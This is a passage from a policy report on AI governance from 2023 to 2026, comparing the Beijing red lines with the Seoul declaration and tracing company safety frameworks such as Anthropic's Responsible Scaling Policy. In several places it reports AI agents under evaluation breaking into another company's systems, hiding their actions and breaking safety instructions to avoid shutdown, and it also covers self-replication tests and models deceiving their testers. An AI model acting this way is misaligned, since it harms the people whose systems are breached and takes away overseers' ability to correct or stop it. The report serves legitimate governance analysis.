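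The panel elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs. It released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, only four months after its first meeting. The report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) covers much more ground than the International AI Safety Report, including health, farming, jobs, languages and child safety. On its website, the panel says its "central warning" is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The members found no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and reported that AI systems in laboratory settings had violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down.

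Much of this resembles the earlier reports. The panel adopts the "evidence dilemma" and cites the International AI Safety Report for it. Besides Bengio, two members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, are senior advisers to that report. The overlap makes the two bodies less likely to contradict each other, but it also means that their agreement is not fully independent confirmation.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes existing forums for developers, governments and scientists, including the AI summits, as "thematic, partial and ad hoc", and comes close to a recommendation when it calls a UN-based platform "one promising option". The criticism of the summits is fair, since each host chose its own subject and guest list, although a UN body could be expected to favour a UN platform.

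Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the report's definition of AI doesn't mention the people who develop and train the models. Salvaggio expects policymakers elsewhere to copy the definition and, as a result, overlook who is accountable. The objection matters for the Oxford scientists' proposals, which depended on placing duties on developers. But the panel also states, in a passage Salvaggio praises, that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm. A government looking for someone to hold responsible could therefore find support in the report.

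In September the panel published its first thematic brief, on an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), explains that the incident was serious because it combined, in a real system, the three things researchers had long expected loss of control to require: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity, but the graver one was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat its uncertainty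 about one as reassuring.

The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system". This definition is far clearer than the "unintended issues of control" in the Bletchley Declaration, and close to what the Oxford scientists had feared. However, 40 experts produced the brief, and no government has signed it. The panel released it as an advance unedited version, and thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual report.

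### What the Geneva dialogue produced

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, just after the preliminary report appeared. More than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. All 193 UN member states were invited, but CADE's count suggests that about 30 did not attend, although Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the event as the first AI forum to bring all 193 together. More governments took part than at the Bletchley, Seoul or Paris summits.

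The dialogue's co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, issued a summary, which counts as a chair's statement because the dialogue produced no declaration. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four points on which the co-chairs saw "emerging convergence": that AI holds promise for development if countries weigh the opportunities against the risks; that gaps in computing power, data and skills persist; that developers and governments must consider human rights, especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life; and that no government or company can govern AI alone and the UN is a good place to meet.

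None of the four areas mentions loss of control or catastrophe, though governments had received the panel's warnings about both less than a week earlier. Although the panel was free to publish its findings, governments did not have to include them in the main points of agreement. Their next opportunity to do so will be in New York in May 2027, when the panel is due to present its next annual report. The co-chairs of that meeting will have a stronger mandate, to hold consultations between governments and agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI.

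### Is this a scientist proposal that became an institution?

People proposed a climate-style expert panel on AI in 2023, a government adopted the idea within weeks, and by 2026 two international groups of experts were publishing regular assessments. But the proposal came mainly from executives and policy specialists, and Sunak had announced the British version before the Oxford statement came out. The statement contains no request for an expert panel, so the labels "carried over", "weakened" and "absent" do not apply.

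The case for crediting the scientists is that many of the same people are involved in IDAIS and the International AI Safety Report. Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs IDAIS. The three other founders of IDAIS, Russell, Yao and Zhang, are all senior advisers to the report's 2026 edition, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI in Beijing is in the writing group. Having already worked together at IDAIS may have made it easier for these scientists to produce a report that both Chinese and Western experts could accept. But Bengio would probably have become chair without IDAIS, because of his prize and his earlier advice to the British government.

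Serving on these bodies gives the scientists a regular way to reach governments but strictly limits what they can say. They can report that tests are becoming unreliable, but they cannot recommend that governments make developers prove their systems safe, as they had asked at Oxford. It is also unclear whether either body will last. Governments have yet to find a permanent home for the International AI Safety Report, and the General Assembly may reconsider the UN panel's mandate at its session beginning in September 2027, when the panel's members will be little more than halfway through their terms.

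## Do the severe risks named at Seoul match the Beijing red lines?

The scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 listed five things that no AI system should do or be able to do. Ten weeks later, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union endorsed a statement in Seoul that describes several AI capabilities as possible sources of "severe risks". Replication, weapons and deception appear in both documents, while power seeking and cyberattacks appear only in the scientists' list. The ministers also did not forbid anything. Evaluators, AI companies and Western governments had been using much of the shared wording since 2023, so the resemblance does not show that the ministers took it from the scientists.

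### The five red lines

The scientists proposed red lines as a way for rival countries to coordinate. Regulators in each country would adopt the same basic requirements, and developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the red lines. The list in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is explicitly incomplete, and the scientists promised to add to it at later meetings.

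The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains the full text of the ministers' statement. The table compares the severe risks in the statement's paragraphs 1.3 and 1.4 with the red lines. Replication and self-improvement have separate rows because the ministers treated them differently, although the scientists put them in a single red line.

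| Red line | Beijing: no AI system should... | Seoul, paragraphs 1.3 and 1.4 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication | be able to copy itself "without explicit human approval and assistance" | "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission" | Weakened |
| Autonomous improvement | be able to improve itself, or create new systems "of similar or greater abilities", on the same terms | Nothing explicit | Absent |
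| Power seeking | "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence" | Nothing | Absent |
| Assisting weapon development | "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", or breach the biological or chemical weapons conventions | Ability to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" with chemical or biological weapons | Weakened |
| Cyberattacks | be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm" | Nothing | Absent |
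| Deception | be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross the other lines | Evading human oversight through "manipulation and deception" | Weakened |

The red lines differ in what they forbid. Those on replication, cyberattacks and deception forbid an ability, so a system would cross them even if it never used that ability. The line on power seeking forbids actions. The line on weapons is mostly about how much a system helps people get them. A model with a deep knowledge of chemistry would stay within it as long as nobody could use the model to get much closer to a weapon.

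The deception line depends on the other four. It covers only a system that regularly misleads its designers or regulators about whether it might cross another line, not a chatbot that flatters its users or invents a reference. The scientists wanted developers to prove safety partly through testing, which is of little use if the system can fool the testers.

Several of the lines are vague. The scientists did not define how much power is "undue" or how much help is "substantial", and they acknowledged that somebody still had to develop methods for turning the lines into tests. They wanted those methods developed before there was a meaningful risk of any system crossing the lines.

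### How close is the wording?

The closest match is on replication, where both texts contain the words "without explicit human approval". But the scientists required approval *and* assistance, so a system that could copy itself unaided would cross the red line even if its operators had agreed to the copying. The ministers wrote approval *or* permission, so consent is enough.

The scientists also ruled out systems that improve themselves or build successors at least as capable. The ministers' word "adaptation" may cover part of this. The term comes from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) defined "autonomous replication and adaptation" as a system's combined ability to make money, use it to obtain more computing power, install itself on new machines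 and improve itself, and change its approach when a strategy fails. A minister who knew this definition would have understood that it included self-improvement, but the statement doesn't define the term, and most readers would not guess that meaning.

METR's definition also includes a modest kind of power seeking, since money and computing power are resources. The scientists' red line on power seeking is much wider and could apply to a system that made itself indispensable to a company or worked to influence an election. A system could also gain power without evading oversight, because people might knowingly hand over more and more decisions to it.

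On weapons, the ministers' text is narrower than the scientists' in some ways and wider in others. The scientists' phrase "weapons of mass destruction" includes nuclear weapons, and their "actors" include governments. The ministers mention only chemical and biological weapons, and only help given to non-state actors such as terrorists. But apart from its reference to the two conventions, the scientists' line covers only the design of weapons, while the ministers' text also covers producing, acquiring, using and delivering them. These later steps may well be harder than design for a small group with little money.

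The absence of cyberattacks is more surprising, because the countries at Bletchley had singled out cybersecurity as an area of special concern six months earlier. Attacks appear in the safety section of the Seoul statement only as something that AI models should be able to withstand. The ministers did not claim that their list of severe risks was complete, so they could have added cyberattacks later.

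The ministers went further than the scientists on deception. They included any manipulation or deception that a system uses to escape human oversight, whatever it is hiding. They also distinguished a system's "capability" (what it can do) from its "propensity" (what it tends to do). The scientists made a similar distinction in referring to a system's "likelihood or capability" to cross a red line. The distinction matters because a model may be able to deceive its testers but never do so, or may often try and fail.

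None of the red lines counts as "carried over", because the ministers did not promise to prevent any of these things and only "recognize" that such capabilities could pose severe risks. Their strongest language is at the end of paragraph 1.4, where they "acknowledge the necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment" of highly autonomous models, including by working with developers on safeguards. The UK government's press release that day, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, overstated this by saying that countries had "committed to working with companies". The British hosts had also made the agreement at Bletchley sound firmer than it was.

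### Red lines and thresholds

A red line is a prohibition, whereas a severe-risk threshold marks the level at which a model's risk would count as severe without mitigation, and a developer who reduces the risk enough may go ahead. In paragraph 1.3, the ministers referred to capabilities that could pose severe risks "without appropriate mitigations". They attached a similar condition to their promise to work on proposals for thresholds before the Paris summit.

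If a model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, testers following the ministers' approach would measure what it can do without safeguards and find it over the threshold. The developer would then add filters, watch for suspicious users and protect the model's files against theft. If these safeguards worked well enough, the company could sell access to the model. The same safeguards might also satisfy the scientists' line on weapons, because a model that never gives the dangerous answer doesn't increase anybody's ability. But they would not satisfy the line on replication, which forbids the ability itself.

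Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023, eight months before Seoul, set out an early system of thresholds. One threshold concerned models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance with biological weapons. Another concerned early signs of autonomous replication, which the company defined as succeeding at half of a set of test tasks. A model that reached either threshold would need much stronger security, and experts would have to try to provoke dangerous behaviour before its release. Anthropic wrote that its goal was "not to prohibit development of these models" but to make their use safe.

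The policy does contain a conditional prohibition, since the company committed to pause training or delay release if its models' capabilities outran its safety measures. A strict threshold can therefore stop a model, which a red line cannot do unless someone tests for it and enforces it. The scientists knew this and attached demands about registration and market access to their list. However, their aim was clearly prohibition. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the organisers' account, describes a proposal to prohibit developing systems with these capabilities.

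*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (March 2025) reported that AI systems had copied themselves in tests. Each had to transfer all its parameters, the numbers that make up the model, to another machine and start running there. These systems had already crossed the scientists' red line because they could copy themselves without help, while under the ministers' standard they had a capability that might pose a severe risk. A regulator applying the ministers' standard would next ask what safeguards surrounded them.

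Journalists did not always distinguish red lines from risk thresholds. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* uses the scientists' term in its headline but describes thresholds beyond which risks would be unacceptable "without safeguards in place". Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, was more careful in the UK government's release, where she spoke of companies setting thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models" and of countries setting thresholds at which risks become severe. Only the companies' thresholds, which they adopted voluntarily, resemble red lines.

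### The red lines in the ministers' session

The one direct public link between the two texts is Brian Tse's remarks in the ministers' session on safety at Seoul. Tse is the founder and chief executive of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation that was among ten academic and civil society groups at the summit. He told the ministers that top scientists had recently agreed on five red lines in Beijing, and gave deception and autonomous replication as examples. The organisers do not list Tse among the Beijing statement's signatories, so he was recommending the red lines from outside the group.

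The interim scientific report found that very good and very bad outcomes were both possible in the near future. Tse argued that, given this uncertainty and the high stakes, governments should take precautions and urgently seek agreement on red lines. He described these as risks that "may be intolerable to the international community", a looser definition than the Beijing scientists' list of forbidden abilities and acts. He pointed to that list and to the Bletchley Declaration's concerns about disinformation, cybersecurity and biosecurity. He also wanted the scientific report to cover the misuse of chemistry as well as biology.

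Tse's proposal used both red lines and thresholds. Governments would first agree on the red lines. An international network, covering China as well as the West, would then continuously test how close models were to crossing them. If a model passed a risk threshold, this would warn that a red line was near and trigger agreed responses, such as compulsory safety research and human oversight "until proven safe". The ministers adopted the idea of thresholds but had no red lines.

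Tse probably did not prompt the ministers to include deception, replication and chemical weapons in their text, because they had almost certainly settled the wording before Tse spoke. The Council of the European Union's *Information to the Council and request for endorsement* (2024) shows that the European Commission discussed drafts with member states on 8 May. On 13 May, nine days before Tse spoke, the Commission submitted what the Council called "final versions". The Council was due to approve them on 21 May. It allowed further adjustments if countries needed them to reach agreement, as long as they did not affect the substance of the EU's positions.

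The arrangements for 22 May also left little room for changes. The ministers were due to meet from 2.20 to 5.40 p.m., according to Asia Business Daily's *One Day Before the 'AI Seoul Summit'*. The statement came out the same day, and the programme for their session, in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), has no item for negotiating a text. Eight of the 27 countries that endorsed the statement, including Indonesia, Israel and Mexico, are not on the list of participants in the same source. Any substantive change that afternoon would therefore have needed the consent of governments that apparently had no representative there.

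If the scientists affected these paragraphs, they must have done so in private, between mid-March and early May. Some signatories of the Beijing statement could have passed on its ideas. For example, IDAIS's *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Kwok-Yan Lam, who heads Singapore's AI safety institute, as a signatory, and Singapore endorsed the ministers' text. Bengio had also signed, and was chairing the scientific report that the ministers discussed. But there is no public evidence that either of them proposed any of the wording.

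### A text without China

China was the only government on the participants' list that did not endorse the ministers' statement. *The AI Seoul Summit*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that the hosts had invited China only to the ministers' meeting, not to the leaders' session the day before. The UK government did not explain in its press release why China had not signed, and wrote that it looked forward to working with China further.

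Paragraphs 1.3 and 1.4 are unlikely to have been China's main objection to the statement. China's initiative of October 2023 calls for AI to remain under human control at all times, and Chinese experts with close links to the government had just signed a much stricter list in Beijing. The Chinese government may have objected to another part of the statement, or to how the hosts had organised the summit.

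Zhipu AI, whose chief executive had signed the red lines, joined the voluntary company commitments that the UK government announced on 21 May, but a promise by one Chinese developer could not replace one by the Chinese government. Much of the value of the Beijing red lines came from Chinese and Western experts accepting them together, and the ministers' statement lacked such joint support.

### Where the shared wording came from

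Both groups could have drawn on ideas already common among people working on AI safety. The clearest source is METR, then called ARC Evals, which proposed the concept of autonomous replication and adaptation in July 2023, according to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. The ministers used METR's exact phrase, while the scientists had written "Autonomous Replication or Improvement".

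Kinniment and colleagues built four simple AI agents from the GPT-4 and Claude models of the time and gave them 12 tasks, ranging from finding a password in a file to carrying out a phishing attack. The agents completed only the easiest tasks and were far from surviving and spreading on their own, but the researchers could not rule out that the next generation would manage it. This worried them because it would be very hard to limit what a system might do once thousands of copies were running outside anyone's control.

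Anthropic developed its policy with substantial advice from ARC Evals, and the policy's two thresholds match the ministers' two paragraphs fairly well. Paragraph 1.3 covers help with weapons, and paragraph 1.4 covers systems that escape control, including by replicating. This is the usual division between misuse and loss of control. British officials had been using it since September 2023, so the ministers did not necessarily take it from a company.

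Governments had already put many of the same risks into official documents. The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), issued the day before the scientists released their Oxford statement, defined a class of models that could pose serious risks to security. One sign of such a model was "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The ministers' phrase about evading human oversight through "manipulation and deception" is very close to this. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency, read the American clause as covering self-replication too. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

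The G7 group of rich democracies had also listed these risks. Its *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* asks developers to consider whether their models could make it easier for people, including "non-state actors", to develop weapons. It also mentions models "making copies of themselves" or training other models. In 2023, Information Age's *G7 warns of AI self-replication risk* treated this as a tacit endorsement of the controversial view that AI might threaten humanity's existence. All seven G7 countries endorsed the ministers' statement in Seoul, and the leaders' declaration from the previous day supports putting the code into practice.

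| Risk | Kinniment and colleagues' definition | G7 code | Biden administration's definition | Beijing red lines | Seoul paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replication | Yes | Yes | Not by name | Yes | Yes |
| Self-improvement | Yes | Models training other models | No | Yes | Not by name |
| Gaining resources or power | Money and computing | No | No | Power and influence | No |
| Help with weapons | No | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Weapons of mass destruction | Chemical and biological |
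| Cyberattacks | As a way to make money | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deceiving overseers | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every risk in the Seoul paragraphs has a precedent in one of the three documents from 2023, so officials could have written both paragraphs without reading the scientists' statement. The scientists probably drew on the same discussions, since their red lines on replication, weapons and cyberattacks also have precedents in those documents.

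The older documents do not explain why the Seoul paragraphs omit nuclear weapons and cyberattacks, which both the G7 and the American government had included. The United States, Britain and France could evidently accept a mention of nuclear weapons in other texts. Perhaps a government outside the G7 objected, or the drafters kept to risks on which a larger and more varied group could easily agree. Cyberattacks pose a further difficulty because, as the G7 code points out, the same skills are useful for defence.

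The phrase "without explicit human approval" is the best evidence for the scientists' influence. It appears in both their statement and the ministers', but nothing like it appears in METR's definition, Anthropic's threshold for replication, the G7 code's clause on copying or the American order's clause on evasion. An official might have borrowed the words from the Beijing statement. But they are ordinary words, and anyone who wanted to exclude routine copying by engineers might have chosen them independently.

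The ministers' omissions, however, suggest that they drew on the older G7 code and American order rather than the Beijing list. Power seeking was the scientists' most distinctive red line and had no close equivalent in either older document. Someone drafting from the Beijing list would have had to deliberately remove power seeking, the requirement for human assistance and the line on cyberattacks, while someone drafting from the older documents would only have had to leave out cyberattacks and nuclear weapons.

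## What became of the risk thresholds promised at Seoul?

Ministers said at Seoul that they would work on proposals for severe-risk thresholds before the Paris summit of February 2025, but they do not appear to have published any. Sixteen AI companies had promised to publish safety frameworks by the same deadline, and ten did. The companies set their own thresholds, however. Anthropic, which wrote the first such framework, has since dropped its promise to stop if it could not keep a model's risks acceptable.

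### What the ministers planned

The governments made their promise in paragraph W3 of the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The ministers "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academics to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations", and to define the capabilities that could pose such risks. They would do this "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the summit in France.

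This wording makes the obligation weak. The ministers wrote "plan" instead of "commit", and stated an ambition to develop proposals instead of promising to publish them. They did not say who would consider the proposals, and they assigned nobody to write them. A government that only sent an official to a few workshops could reasonably claim to have kept its word.

The UK government's press release described the ministers as "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds", but the word "shared" is not in W3. The difference matters because only a common threshold would have come close to the uniform requirements in the Beijing statement.

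Some preparatory work did follow. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, held a public consultation on thresholds in the summer of 2024. That November, the British AI Safety Institute helped organise a conference in San Francisco where developers and researchers discussed safety frameworks. Neither was a negotiation among the governments that had endorsed W3, and neither led to thresholds in their name.

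The Paris summit was the obvious place for governments to present any work they had done on the thresholds. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, a scathing article in an AI policy newsletter, concluded that the summit had entirely ignored Seoul's promises on thresholds. According to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from a British defence institute, the programme also left out any follow-up from the firms that had promised frameworks. The French hosts had other priorities, but W3 was a promise by 27 countries and the European Union, and any of them could have published a proposal without a summit.

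### What the companies promised

The companies' promise, announced a day before the ministers', was firmer. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the 16 signatories promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the Paris summit. Under paragraph II, each company would set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and would monitor how close its models were to them. Under paragraph IV, "in the extreme", the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds.

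This promise uses a strong verb and makes clear who must act. Its weakness is that each company defines its own thresholds, so a company that set its threshold high enough would never have to stop anything. Governments may contribute only "as appropriate". The signatories agreed that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but did not specify who would assess this.

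The companies also have a way out, because their approaches to all eight numbered paragraphs, including the promise to stop, "may evolve" as long as they explain the changes publicly.

### Who published a framework

The American firms Nvidia and Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI also signed on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit opened (MLex, 2025). This brought the number of signatories to 20.

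The best independent count comes from METR, the evaluator whose work on autonomous replication the ministers had drawn on. METR came up with the idea of frontier safety policies in 2023, so it has some stake in their success. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve published frameworks in March 2025, a month after the deadline. The December update also lists twelve, from ten of the original 16 signatories plus Magic and Nvidia. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, gives the same total for early 2026.

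Six signatories had published nothing when METR compiled its list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. The six include all three Chinese signatories and Mistral, the French developer that the Paris hosts promoted heavily. Zhipu's chief executive had also signed the scientists' red lines in Beijing. The commitments carry no penalty for missing the deadline.

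The promise covers what a framework must contain as well as its publication. The table shows which of the twelve frameworks contained the elements required by paragraphs II and IV, according to METR's December 2025 comparison.

| Company | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
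| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Naver | No | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No | No | No |

Only six of the 20 signatories had all three. Even that count is generous, because METR recorded only whether a framework contained each element, not how strict it was. Google DeepMind and Meta also included qualifications that do not appear in the Seoul text. Google DeepMind wrote, in the version it published just before Paris, that its adoption of the measures "may depend on" whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta limited its protection against theft of its most dangerous models to what was "commercially practicable".

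The frameworks do cover two subjects from the Beijing list that the ministers had left out. The most common categories are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, the last of which is close to the scientists' line on self-improvement. Only some of the frameworks include autonomous replication and deception, and none has a category for power seeking as such. Anthropic had a replication threshold in 2023 but downgraded it in October 2024, five months after Seoul, so that reaching it would lead to more testing but not automatically require stronger safeguards. The company had decided that replication at that level did not justify them.

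### Anthropic drops its promise to stop

METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, between September 2023 and July 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Anthropic removed that language in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026.

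One of several reasons Anthropic (2026) gave was that its thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risks were low, but the tests did not prove that the risks were high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

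Anthropic also argued that at higher levels it would need some safeguards that no single company could implement. RAND had described its most demanding standard for protecting a model from theft as "currently not possible". Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.

The most important argument was that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive told *TIME* it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead".

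Williams and Freund think the competitive problem is real, but they point out that the promise was never unconditional. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Version 2.0, published in October 2024, widened the exception to cover a competitor that was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. They also say the old policy gave Anthropic a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had passed a threshold, because doing so could force the company to stop.

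Their first reaction to the change was nevertheless "rather negative", and they still see serious drawbacks. Anthropic is now more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable, and other companies may use its decision as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. They came to accept the new version partly because it requires regular public reports on risk, including the risks of models used only inside the company. But Anthropic largely assesses itself in these reports. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

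Whether Anthropic also broke its promise at Seoul depends on how one reads the clause about evolving approaches. The company published the new policy and explained its reasons, which is all the clause requires. But if a signatory can use the clause to drop the promise to stop, paragraph IV never bound anyone, and the governments that announced it as a world first secured very little. The more natural reading is that a company may change how it keeps its risks below the thresholds but must still stop if it can't. On that reading, Anthropic no longer fully accepts what it signed.

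### A current threshold, and what happened when Anthropic met it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research and development. The last is meant to identify the start of dramatic "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems.

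A model meets this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other way to meet it is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also at twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

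"Twice the rate" means two years' progress in one. Suppose that growth in computing power and better algorithms normally produce a ninefold improvement in a year by the company's measure. Two years would produce an 81-fold improvement (nine times nine), so doubling the rate means achieving that in one year. This is a much higher threshold than doubling researchers' productivity.

Anthropic itself decides whether it has met the threshold. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company does next. They must inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on competitors being just as dangerous, the board and the trust must approve it. An outside reviewer must examine a report on a model past this threshold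 if the public version leaves out important information. Reviewers can publish their criticisms but cannot stop a release.

Once the threshold is met, Anthropic has to pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all its critical AI development work, test its models' behaviour systematically and improve its own attempts to break its safeguards, but it does not have to stop development. In a separate column, the company recommends a much higher standard for the whole industry, under which a developer should make a "strong argument" that no user, thief or employee could use its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models themselves are unlikely to cause one. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to delay development until it meets such a standard only if it is clearly ahead of its competitors,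 or if all the relevant competitors can already make the argument.

On 10 November 2026, days before its shares began trading, Anthropic disclosed in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement on the company's website. Anthropic based the determination on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what current models had done. In documentation dated 9 November, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model did not meet the threshold.

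Outsiders could check only part of this. In its August risk report, Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw an unredacted copy, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's figures. It thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned against that view. Some of the forecasts METR saw remain confidential, so readers of the prospectus know that Anthropic expects dramatic acceleration but not which future models it has in mind or when it expects them.

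On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment, and no security incident had prompted the delay, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic might extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. It would also try a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model in research on more capable ones, though Amodei wanted legislators to consider 60 to 90 days, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

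This was a real restraint and went further than the policy's plans for the threshold, but the company chose it voluntarily and can decide when to end it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a general halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This test is much vaguer than a threshold. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent after the announcement, so investors at least did not regard a short delay as ruinous.

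### Laws that require frameworks

Some of what the companies promised voluntarily is now required by law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for their frontier models. The framework must describe, among other things, the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. According to Anthropic, New York's RAISE Act also requires such frameworks.

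The EU's code of practice spells out what its AI Act requires of developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Companies that sign the code must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Because the EU had endorsed W3, the code is perhaps the closest thing to a governmental follow-up. But only one of the statement's signatories produced it, and it came after the Paris summit.

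These rules are a clear advance on Seoul because a company can no longer decline to publish a safety framework, and in California it must also follow the one it publishes. But both the Californian law and the European code let the developer define the thresholds or tiers, so two competing companies can lawfully set different ones. Anthropic now has a separate document for its legal obligations and continues to call its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary.

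### Do company thresholds meet the Beijing demand?

The scientists in Beijing wanted regulators in different countries to share requirements that developers show convincingly that their systems would not cross the red lines. The companies' thresholds do not meet this demand. At Anthropic, the same people who want to release a model decide whether its risks are acceptable, and the company can change the standard from one model to the next.

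Just as important, the scientists' proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer, so if nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous, that would be a reason to hold it back. Anthropic was in roughly this position with biological weapons. It added stronger safeguards as a precaution and then released its models. This may have been sensible, but the company did not have to convince any regulator.

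Anthropic's threshold for automated research also differs from the red line. The scientists ruled out systems that can improve themselves without human approval and assistance, but a company could meet the threshold by doubling its rate of progress while people still approve every step. Meeting the threshold is better seen as a warning that the red line may be near.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are a weakened version of the Beijing demand, despite the strong promise in paragraph IV. W3 is weaker still, since the governments promised only to work on proposals. Anthropic's recommendations to the industry come closest to what the scientists asked for. The company writes that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to govern all frontier developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate.

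## Did governments build the independent testing that the scientists asked for?

Governments set up public institutes to test AI models and linked them in a network, but they did not introduce the compulsory independent audits that the scientists had asked for. The network cannot order a developer to submit a model for testing or withhold one from release, and China is not a member. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work inside their companies. This comes closer to the access the scientists wanted, but the companies choose the evaluators and have a large say in the terms.

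### From audits to safety cases

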